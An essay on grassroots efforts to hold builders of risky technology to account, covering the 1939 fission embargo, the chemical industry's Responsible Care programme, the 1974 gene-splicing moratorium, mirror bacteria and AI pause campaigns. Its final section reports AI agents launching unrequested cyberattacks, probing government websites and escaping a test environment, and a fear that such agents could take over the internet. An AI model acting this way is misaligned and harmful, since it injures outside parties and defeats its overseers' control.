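# How grassroots technical communities have tried to hold builders of risky technology to account

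## What technical communities ask of builders, and how to tell whether a promise held

The people who understand a new technology best are often the first to worry about it, but most of them have no authority over its builders. Since the 1930s, physicists, biologists, programmers and hobbyists have asked laboratories and companies to postpone an experiment, withhold a paper, fix a flaw, turn away a customer or write down a safety policy, though no law required it. Builders have often agreed, but it is harder to find out whether they kept their word once doing so meant giving something up.

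A *grassroots technical community* is a group of people with expert knowledge of a technology who organise informally and have no legal power over those who build it. A *builder* is the laboratory, company or project that develops the technology. A *voluntary safeguard* is a precaution that a builder takes without being legally required to.

None of these groups has the power to compel builders, and some are grassroots only in a loose sense. Enrico Fermi had just won a Nobel Prize when colleagues pressed him in 1939 to keep his uranium results secret. The biologists who called in 1974 for a pause in certain gene-splicing experiments were pausing their own work, so the community and the builders were partly the same people. Foundations have paid for some of the organising. Maurer, in *Self-Governance in Science* (2017), recounts how the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations asked his Berkeley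 project to help biologists write an anti-terrorism standard. The boundaries are even less clear in AI. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, borrows a definition of the AI community that includes campaigners and non-profit staff as well as researchers and students. Hobbyists who do biology outside universities and companies come closest to the literal meaning of "grassroots".

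### Why a promise is hard to keep

Suppose two builders, A and B, can each show restraint, and a builder who does so loses 3 units of value, for example because a product ships late. Restraint also makes an accident less likely. Since the public tends to blame a whole field for one firm's accident, each builder's restraint is worth 2 units to A and 2 to B.

| | B restrains | B does not |
|---|---|---|
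| **A restrains** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A does not** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If both keep the safeguard, each gains 2 + 2 and gives up 3, which leaves 1. But A does better by 1 if it drops the safeguard, whatever B does. It gets 2 instead of 1 if B keeps the safeguard, and 0 instead of −1 if B drops it. The same is true for B, so both drop it and end up with 0, although both would have preferred to get 1 each. This is called *free riding*, benefiting from someone else's restraint without exercising any oneself, and it can happen without anyone being wicked.

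With a fine of 2 for breaking the promise, A gets 0 from breaking it if B restrains and −2 if B does not, so A does better by 1 to restrain in either case. Any fine above 1 would make restraint the better choice. A buyer who deals only with builders that restrain has the same effect if its business is worth 2 to A, but not if it is worth only half a point.

Inspection changes the odds of getting caught. If cheating earns a builder 1, the fine is 2, and the chance of discovery is one in four, the expected penalty is 0.5, which is less than the gain. If an outside inspector raises the chance to three in four, the expected penalty rises to 1.5, which is more than the gain. Inspection doesn't change the builder's payoffs if the findings carry no penalty.

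A will hold back without enforcement, whatever B does, if A is so large, or so closely identified with the field, that its own restraint is worth 4 to it. B will then free-ride on A's restraint.

The table leaves out time. A builder with a good name may earn a little extra every year, and it risks that income if it cheats. Maurer takes the standard treatment from the economist Carl Shapiro, in whose model a firm keeps to a costly standard if customers spot cheating at once or if the future value of its good name exceeds the one-off profit from cheating. An extra 1 a year, discounted at 10 per cent, is worth about 10 today, so the firm would have to gain more than 10 from cheating to come out ahead. A firm in a race for a very large prize may well expect to gain more from cheating than its good name is worth.

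Nuclear physicists faced a real two-builder problem in 1939. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard feared a German atomic bomb and wanted the laboratories working on uranium fission to stop publishing. According to Maurer, only two groups were really competing, Fermi's at Columbia University in New York and Frédéric Joliot's in Paris. Columbia offered to delay publishing its key result, the number of neutrons that fission releases, if Paris would do the same. Joliot disliked secrecy and thought a bomb was remote, but he worried most that others would publish if he did not. He cited a rumour that another American group already had similar results. Szilard replied that the rumour was false and that this group had joined the embargo. Joliot published anyway on April 22, and Columbia then published too. The papers helped persuade the British and German governments to start secret atomic programmes.

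A year later the embargo worked, at least in America. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit set up a review committee under the National Academy of Sciences, and journal editors agreed to send it fission papers before printing them. Szilard no longer had to persuade each laboratory separately. Nearly all work in the field passed through one journal, *Physical Review*, so an author who wanted to break the embargo had almost nowhere else to publish. The committee was only part of the reason it worked, because the war had also changed minds by then, and French and British physicists had already stopped publishing. Maurer thinks the missing American results led German scientists to pursue a much harder route to plutonium, and that this largely explains why they never built a working reactor.

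### Private power and private politics

The journal editors had what Maurer calls private power, meaning that other people could not do without them. He develops the idea most fully for companies. *The New Self-Governance* (Maurer, 2017) compares six industries, including tuna, timber, coffee and artificial DNA, in which large buyers imposed rules on their suppliers that no government had written. Suppliers in these industries have high fixed costs and thin margins, so they need a steady volume of orders. Switching suppliers is a nuisance for a big buyer, but losing that buyer may put the supplier out of business.

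Buyers can impose a standard without agreeing among themselves, because once enough of them insist on it, the remaining demand is too small to cover the fixed costs of even one supplier that ignores it. For example, the tuna processor StarKist announced that it would buy only fish caught by dolphin-safe methods, and two competitors followed almost immediately. Together the three sold 84 per cent of the canned tuna in the United States. By 2007 fishing was killing 3,000 dolphins a year, down from 80,000.

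Such buyers also have a reason to enforce the rules, since they lose customers if a supplier's cheating is discovered. Maurer uses this to answer Shapiro's pessimistic model, in which the enforcer gains nothing from compliance. An older example is Underwriters Laboratories, a private American testing body that grew out of fire insurance. Manufacturers paid its fees, but insurers required its certificate, so it could not be lenient with manufacturers without losing the insurers.

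An agreement among rivals to punish a rule-breaker can violate antitrust law, which forbids competitors to combine against others in trade. During the Great Depression, a guild of American fashion makers refused to supply shops that it judged unethical, and ran its own audits, trials and appeals. At least 12,000 retailers cooperated, though more than half of them protested that they had no choice. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down on antitrust grounds.

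*Private politics* is the other half of the account, and the term has two senses. Maurer mostly means the bargaining over what a private standard will contain, in which members threaten to leave, rival standards compete for support, and companies fighting for market share have to watch what shoppers think. *Private Politics* (Baron, 2003) uses the term for any conflict that the parties settle without relying on law or government, including the contest for public support. This sense fits campaigners better. Baron gives the example of Greenpeace, which could have lobbied for a ban on a class of refrigerant gases in drinks machines but instead targeted Coca-Cola directly, with posters of the company's polar bears on a melting ice cap.

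A technical community usually starts with private politics, because it can threaten only a reputation. Its best hope is often to win over someone with private power. Forest campaigners did this in the 1990s when they shamed large home-improvement chains into favouring certified timber. The campaign worked on the chains and their big suppliers, but house builders, a more scattered and competitive trade, kept buying the cheapest wood from small landowners.

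Scientists often have no powerful buyer to appeal to, and a small minority can then stop everything. Maurer watched three of about eighty members persuade a group of geneticists not to hold a long-planned vote. In the later project on an anti-terrorism standard, one dissenter prevailed over almost two hundred colleagues. Maurer helped organise both efforts and admits that his account may be subjective. His six industries are also among the best studied, which probably biases the sample towards schemes that had some effect. The mechanism looks sound to both sceptics and believers only where a powerful buyer exists, and a community that cannot find one has to return to the options in the table above.

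### An industry that policed itself without penalties

The best measurements of a voluntary programme come from the American chemical industry. Companies ran the programme themselves, so it is not a grassroots case, but it is a good test of how well promises work when nobody punishes a breach. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and industry polls suggested that most people did not distinguish between companies. The trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices, which every member had to adopt. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions, according to a Canadian case study by Moffet, Bregha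 and Middelkoop.

Members graded their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the form. The codes governed a firm's practices but not its results. For example, a member had to pursue "ongoing reduction" of waste but could choose the amount. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when researchers examined the programme, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

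In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this worked. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that federal rules require plants to report. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated the normal emissions for a plant of a given size and line of business. Each plant's score was how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and because members were large, they owned roughly a third of the plants.

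Members were dirtier than their peers, even allowing for size and sector, and they improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical model, they improved more slowly. King and Lenox also compared each firm only with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between firms but relies only on those that joined or left during the period. In that comparison, the estimate is still negative but no longer statistically significant. The results are therefore decent evidence against any benefit but thin evidence of harm. Meanwhile, the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members kept improving at their old pace.

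Later economists questioned these estimates because firms choose whether to join. A dirty firm might join because it needs help, and would then look bad for reasons unrelated to the programme. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, raised this objection and added that the production figures behind King and Lenox's estimates were noisy. To address these problems, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for influences on a firm's decision to join that should not affect pollution at the plant being studied, such as the circumstances of the firm's other plants. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), was less favourable to the programme. It covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside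 the programme.

The same two economists found that membership did reduce accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) reports a cut of 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 per cent. A different method, which matches members with similar non-members, gave a cut of only 0.66 per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore quite uncertain, but both estimates show a reduction, and they are the main evidence that a code without penalties can do some good. One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the owner's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. In the table's terms, a firm gets back more of what it spends on preventing explosions than on cutting emissions.

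The industry wanted to protect its shared reputation, and it seems to have had some success. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that one company's accident did more harm to other chemical firms after a major industry crisis, and less once the self-regulatory body existed.

King and Lenox contrast this with nuclear power, where the operators' own safety institute had a reputation for success. The institute was backed by a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders" who are independent enough to be fair and close enough to the facts to know what is happening.

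### Four tests of a promise

It is easy to praise a promise on the day somebody makes it. Four questions help to judge it later:

1. Did the builder adopt it, in words definite enough to break?
2. Did the builder obey it?
3. Could outsiders check?
4. Did it survive a real cost, meaning a time when breaking it would have paid?

A *commitment that held* is one that passes all four tests. Joliot's case fails the first, since he never agreed to Szilard's terms. The American embargo of 1940 does much better because editors adopted it, authors complied, the committee could see the manuscripts, and physicists gave up the credit that comes with publishing first. Responsible Care easily passes the first test, but there is little evidence on the second beyond the members' own reports. Outsiders could check emissions only because federal law already required plants to disclose them. King and Lenox say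 a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

People checking a promise most often fail to establish whether keeping it required the company to give anything up. A company can easily keep a promise not to do something it never planned to do, but an untested promise may still be sincere. This problem is acute for AI companies' safety frameworks, their published policies on dangerous capabilities, because many of the promises in them concern systems that did not exist when the companies made those promises.

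A promise can also be kept without doing any good. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the chemical industry answered its critics by pointing out that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member of Responsible Care had to obtain third-party certification, much as the critics had wanted. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) looked at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

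Both studies could have missed a small benefit. A simpler explanation, if certifiers mostly examined management practices, is that a plant can show an auditor its waste-reduction plan every year and go on producing the same waste. In timber, Maurer notes, even when a landowner keeps a promise to leave a forest standing, loggers usually make up the lost wood from uncertified land elsewhere.

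## Agreeing to stop work: gene splicing, mirror bacteria and calls for an AI pause

A *moratorium* is an agreed temporary stop to a defined kind of work. People who join one can give up more than physicists did in the fission embargo of 1940, when they held back their papers but went on with their experiments. The best-known example is from 1974, when molecular biologists in several countries put off a class of gene-splicing experiments that many of them were eager to do.

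### How biologists agreed to stop

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to know whether a virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. He chose SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his team also planned to put the spliced DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg on June 28 to object. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Pollack objected because SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and Berg was about to put its genes into a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

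Berg checked Pollack's view with other scientists. Some felt that nobody should do certain experiments until they knew more, and that autumn Berg told his team to postpone the bacterial step. The delay became indefinite when a co-worker moved to Michigan.

Two years later the question concerned more than one laboratory. Herbert Boyer's group in San Francisco had found an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, so any two pieces cut with it will join. In June 1973 Boyer told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small specialist meeting in New Hampshire, that researchers had used the enzyme to join two plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. Someone called out that they could now combine any DNA. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss hazards. On the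 last morning the remaining participants took about half an hour to vote for a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. *Science* printed the letter in September.

The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. He and six colleagues met for one day in April 1974 and published their conclusions on July 18. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

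- making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to form toxins, where the strain did not already have it;
- linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

The committee asked researchers to "carefully weigh" a third kind of experiment, splicing animal DNA into plasmids or bacterial viruses, but they could go ahead with it. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to appoint an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975 to decide what to do next. A biologist reading the request in July could therefore tell whether it covered a given experiment and roughly when the question would come up again.

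The request immediately disrupted some people's work. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama wrote to hundreds of colleagues that he was giving up experiments of the first type that he already had under way. Others found the wording careless. *Nature* dropped a word when it printed the request, so the published version seemed to ban the long-standing work of the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson. He wrote in to complain that its tone was pompous.

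About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met from February 24 to 27, 1975, at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. Working groups had drafted proposals for the meeting. The plasmid group brought a long, strict report. The animal virus group had not realised that a draft was due and wrote two pages the night before the conference opened. One of its members, Andrew Lewis of the NIH, refused to sign and wrote a dissent demanding safer carrier organisms first. A day later his colleagues had moved much closer to his position.

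The most useful new idea was "biological containment", which the British molecular biologist Sydney Brenner promoted energetically. Researchers would work with weakened strains that could not survive outside the laboratory, so safety would not depend only on sealed rooms and careful handling. This gave them a practical way to restart their work. On the final morning, a large majority backed Brenner's motion that work should resume with safeguards. The organisers' full statement, written overnight, then passed with four or five votes against. One opponent, Stanley Cohen of Stanford, protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording.

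Within a day, the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for the laboratories the NIH funded, and full guidelines followed in June 1976. Until then, only the opinion of colleagues had held scientists to the pause, but now a laboratory that ignored the rules could lose its grants. The NIH supported a large part of American molecular biology and even some leading laboratories in Paris, so it had much the same power over biologists as journal editors had over physicists in 1940.

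### Who obeyed

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, concludes that scientists universally observed the 1974 moratorium. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a federal bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan reports no known violations during the voluntary phase. Nobody inspected laboratories in those months, so both rely on the absence of any publicly known breach. This is meaningful evidence because biologists get credit for experiments by publishing them, and a paper on a deferred experiment would have exposed its author. But somebody could have done the work secretly and published after Asilomar.

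The first known breach came in early 1977, when the rules were in force and several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for six months, wanted to copy the rat insulin gene using a new plasmid called pBR322. The NIH advisory committee approved the plasmid in January, but the guidelines also required the NIH director to certify it. Boyer's laboratory heard about the approval by telephone from the committee's meeting in Miami and told Ullrich, who took it as permission. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid for the rat growth hormone gene.

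Cook-Deegan reconstructs what happened next:

| 1977 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 4 | At a laboratory meeting, Ullrich learns that the director has not certified pBR322 |
| March 1 | An NIH official confirms this to the laboratory's director, Howard Goodman |
| March 2 | Ullrich confirms that he has cloned the insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned |
| March 19 | After the department chair, William Rutter, talks to the NIH's deputy director, Ullrich destroys the bacteria |
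| April 18 | The NIH certifies another plasmid, with which Ullrich clones the gene again |
| May 23 | Rutter and Goodman announce the result to the press without mentioning the first attempt |
| July 7 | The NIH certifies pBR322 |
| September 30 | *Science* publishes Nicholas Wade's report on the breach |

The public learned of the breach from a journalist, more than six months after Rutter had discussed the matter with a senior NIH official. Senate hearings followed in November. The university and the NIH both investigated and took no further action. Nearly two decades later, lawyers in the university's fight with the drug company Eli Lilly over the insulin patent obtained documents and testimony that the investigators had not had. In 1995 the trial judge questioned the findings of both inquiries and some of what senators had heard. An appeals court later overturned his ruling that the patent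 was unenforceable, although it held the claims invalid on other grounds. The two sides agreed that the breach began as a mistake but disagreed about what the laboratory's researchers did once they knew.

The episode was slightly absurd in terms of safety, because pBR322 was safer than the plasmid Ullrich had to use instead. It is mixed evidence on whether the rules worked. Ullrich did destroy the clone and start over in the middle of a race, but an outsider could not have discovered any of this from the published paper.

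Two other cases suggest that the funder could penalise researchers when it chose to. Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist who openly called the dangers imaginary, came under suspicion when an environmental group's freedom of information request turned up no safety agreement for his experiments. Investigators eventually cleared his laboratory of breaking the guidelines, but his gene-splicing grants were on hold for five months. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad, deliberately violating the gene-splicing guidelines and the rules on human subjects. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no comparable penalties in its early years.

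Companies without NIH money had no grants to lose, but Irving Johnson, who ran research at Eli Lilly, later recalled that his organisation halted work until after Asilomar. Grace and Cook-Deegan report that privately funded laboratories later followed the guidelines voluntarily. Cook-Deegan thinks that they feared the hazard at first, and later feared that a scandal would end public support for the whole field. The prospect of legislation was another reason to comply, since members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research within a few years and many people expected one to pass.

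At least one company also gave up little by following the rules. *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) compares Genentech, then a small start-up, with university groups at Harvard and UCSF. Genentech was the first to synthesise human insulin. It used a gene that chemists had assembled from scratch, so it avoided the strictest rules, which applied to DNA taken from human cells. The Harvard group had to take its experiments to a high-security military laboratory in England. Genentech did comply, but this is weaker evidence than Ullrich's destroyed clone, because the rules slowed its rivals more than they slowed Genentech.

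### Who was left out, and was the stop needed?

On the third day at Asilomar, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists. The signatories, who included the geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, did not believe molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a real part in the decision. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Berg had chosen the guests himself from people with expertise in the research, and the organisers had excluded the questions that worried many outsiders most, such as biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people.

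Excluding those questions made agreement easier, because virologists could say which strain of *E. coli* survives in the gut but probably couldn't settle anything about eugenics. The excluded questions came up again in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a new containment laboratory. In 1976 the city council imposed its own moratorium while a board of local residents studied the matter. The board concluded that the work could go ahead with some extra precautions, and the council lifted the moratorium early in 1977. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, then went to a National Academy meeting in Washington, where he complained that nobody had invited him and asked who was going to control the research.

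Scientists had feared that public involvement would stifle their field. In Cambridge it delayed their work by some months and led to a rancorous debate, and the residents reached conclusions close to the scientists' own.

James Watson, who had worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, had signed the July 1974 request, but at Asilomar he called for an end to the moratorium without the strict categories that the plasmid group proposed. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months. Watson had a point, though, because the conference had little evidence that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become dangerous. A meeting of experts in 1977 largely dismissed that fear, but the NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978. Scientists also learned, as Grace notes, that DNA often moves between species in nature, so the new hybrids were less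 unnatural than they had seemed.

The stop lasted about seven months. That seems a short delay to accept as a precaution against a cancer-causing gut microbe, when nobody could say how likely one was. Watson's objection is stronger against the years of restrictions that followed. It also points to a problem with any moratorium on research, because some of the experiments on hold could have shown whether the danger was real.

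### Mirror bacteria

Half a century later, biologists called for work to stop at a much earlier stage. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make mirror-image proteins, which interest drug developers because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of these reversed molecules. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that nobody should make one without strong evidence that it would be safe.

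Their argument starts from the fact that biological defences depend on molecular shape. Part of the immune response relies on enzymes that chop up an invader's proteins, and those enzymes would fail on mirror proteins. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in a mirror cell, and many microbes that eat bacteria could not digest it. If such a cell escaped, it might therefore infect people, animals and plants while facing few natural enemies. They argue that it would not necessarily starve, even though most food has a handedness too, because it could live on simple nutrients that have none, or an engineer could equip it to use ordinary sugar. How fast it would grow outdoors is hard to establish without building one, which they expected to take at least a decade.

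Some of those who signed had wanted to build such a cell. Adamala, at the University of Minnesota, had received federal money for early work towards one but gave up the goal. She and her colleagues asked funders to refuse any project that aimed to create a mirror organism, but not to restrict the chemistry of mirror-image drugs. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. No laboratory had to follow these recommendations.

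Deciding where to stop is hard. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would help chemists make longer mirror-image drugs, but it is also one of the main missing pieces of a mirror cell. Berg's committee could specify which experiments to halt by their ingredients, whereas a ban on the finished organism lets everyone work toward it from different directions and argue about the last step. Restraint here has been sincere in some cases, but it has required fairly little sacrifice because nobody has yet had to give up a mirror bacterium that was nearly ready.

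### Asking AI companies to pause

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that others could verify. They wanted the laboratories and outside experts to use that time to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to pause. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

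No leading company paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. The company could therefore have promised a short pause with almost no change to its plans. Two months after the letter, Google announced that it was training its next model, Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, founded his own AI company the same year.

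Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, later argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the 2023 proposal made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. He says that year's models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair challenge, and Berg's committee had an answer to it, because the months before Asilomar were meant for working out containment. Supporters of the 2023 letter can reply that its signatories also wanted time for laws and audits, which did not require stronger models.

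The institute's next big effort, in October 2025, went further. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and strong public support. Well over 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. The statement had no expiry date, and nobody had the job of deciding when its conditions had been met. Cook-Deegan uses the phrase "a ban I don't want to call a ban" for moratoria that are only nominally temporary.

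In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that it stop its race towards more powerful AI. Michael Trazzi began another hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. He asked only that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. The strikers got press coverage, but neither company stopped.

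Trazzi's wording is clever because it removes the usual excuse, that a company cannot slow down alone. A company that says this should have no difficulty promising to slow down if others do too. Leaders have said similar things. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused, and he said he thought so.

A builder who makes such an offer gives up nothing until somebody accepts it. After that, whether the agreement holds depends on how quickly each side can see what the other is doing. Take the two builders A and B again, and suppose they receive their payoffs every month for a year. If both restrain, A gets 1 a month, or 12 in all. If A secretly cheats, it gets 2 a month until B notices, after which both drop the safeguard and get 0. A therefore gets only 2 in all if B notices after one month, but 16 if B takes eight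 months, which is more than it would get from restraint. The offer is only credible here if cheating comes to light within six months. That deadline would be much shorter if a brief lead were enough to win the race.

### The slowdown debate of 2026

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes the statement as part of the background to later events.

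On September 12 Amodei published his essay, which gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and progress had sped up drastically since roughly that summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, some of them on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

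Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The last step extends coordination to authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei's "pacing" does not mean that anyone stops training models.

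Altman agreed the same day, promising that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Hassabis also responded favourably, as did Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models. In the example with A and B, evaluators inside a company matter because they shorten the time in which it can cheat unnoticed.

Others asked why these men should be the ones to decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. He doubts that the industry should police itself. Science for the People had raised much the same objection to molecular biologists policing themselves in 1975. The objection is stronger here, because Amodei and his rivals stood to make far more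 money from the rules they were discussing.

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, making subscriptions worth less. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not, Huamani reports, to a company that slows down by itself or to companies that lobby for regulation.

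Safety is hard to use as a defence in such a case. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding among engineers, despite their argument that cheap bids would lead to dangerous structures. The plaintiffs may find it harder to prove that there was an agreement, since much of their evidence is an essay and some friendly replies on social media. Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said there was no need to wait for one. President Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

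Whatever the court decides, the suit puts companies in an odd position. A company can slow down on its own with little legal risk, but it would lose ground to competitors that keep going. A joint agreement would make a slowdown bearable, but it is legally suspect.

One company, OpenAI, did stop for a time that September, though campaigners had not persuaded it to. On September 25 it disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had acted unexpectedly while searching federal government websites. Hours later it said it had paused training of its latest models, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) adds that agents had broken out of a secure test environment the previous weekend, despite the improvements OpenAI had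 made after the Hugging Face attack. It was the company's second pause of this kind. Chemical firms similarly prevented explosions more reliably than they cut emissions. Agents that escape from a test are a direct problem for the company that runs it, and the company can fix that problem without its rivals' consent.

Anthropic went further on November 30. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that it was holding back the training of a model. The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), sets out principles for legislation and lists things Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) gives the figures. Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model help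 improve the next one. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

The gap between 14 days and 60 fits the logic of free riding fairly well. A company will bear a small burden alone and a larger one if its competitors must bear it too. It is harder to say how much the six weeks cost. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect serious damage, although many things move a share price. The company's safety policy had included a unilateral promise to pause, which it dropped in February. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't. His larger complaint is that by racing to the front to set a good example, Anthropic makes everyone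 else race as well.

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also wants to pace AI development. If the companies try to agree on limits, they will need a way to tell when a model has reached one. The 2023 letter lacked one, because there was no agreed way to measure whether a model was "more powerful than GPT-4".

### Can AI companies copy 1974?

| | Gene splicing, 1974 | Pause letter, 2023 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Anthropic's delay, 2026 |
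|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who was to stop** | Laboratories in many countries | Every AI laboratory | Everyone | One company |
| **Common funder** | The NIH, for much of the field | None | None | None |
| **Length** | About seven months | At least six months | No end date | At least six weeks |
| **Way to resume** | A conference with a date, then written rules | Shared safety protocols, still to be written | Scientific consensus and public support | Training starts in January |
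| **Did they stop?** | Yes, as far as anyone knows | No | No | Announced, still under way in early December |

AI looks easier to pause than gene splicing in only one respect, the number of builders. Only a handful of companies can train the most advanced models, while gene splicing was spreading to any competent laboratory with the right enzyme. But small numbers did not help in 1939, when just two laboratories mattered and Joliot published anyway. Amodei's plan also depends on the cooperation of authoritarian governments, which have no reason to trust an arrangement among American companies.

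A bigger obstacle is that no single funder could make all AI companies obey a pause. Biologists kept to their voluntary pause for seven months before the NIH had any rules to enforce, so funding cannot explain why they complied at first. It does help to explain why the restrictions lasted for years afterwards, when many scientists no longer believed in the danger. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, who mostly want better models sooner. The antitrust suit shows that the companies may also be sued if they try to discipline one another.

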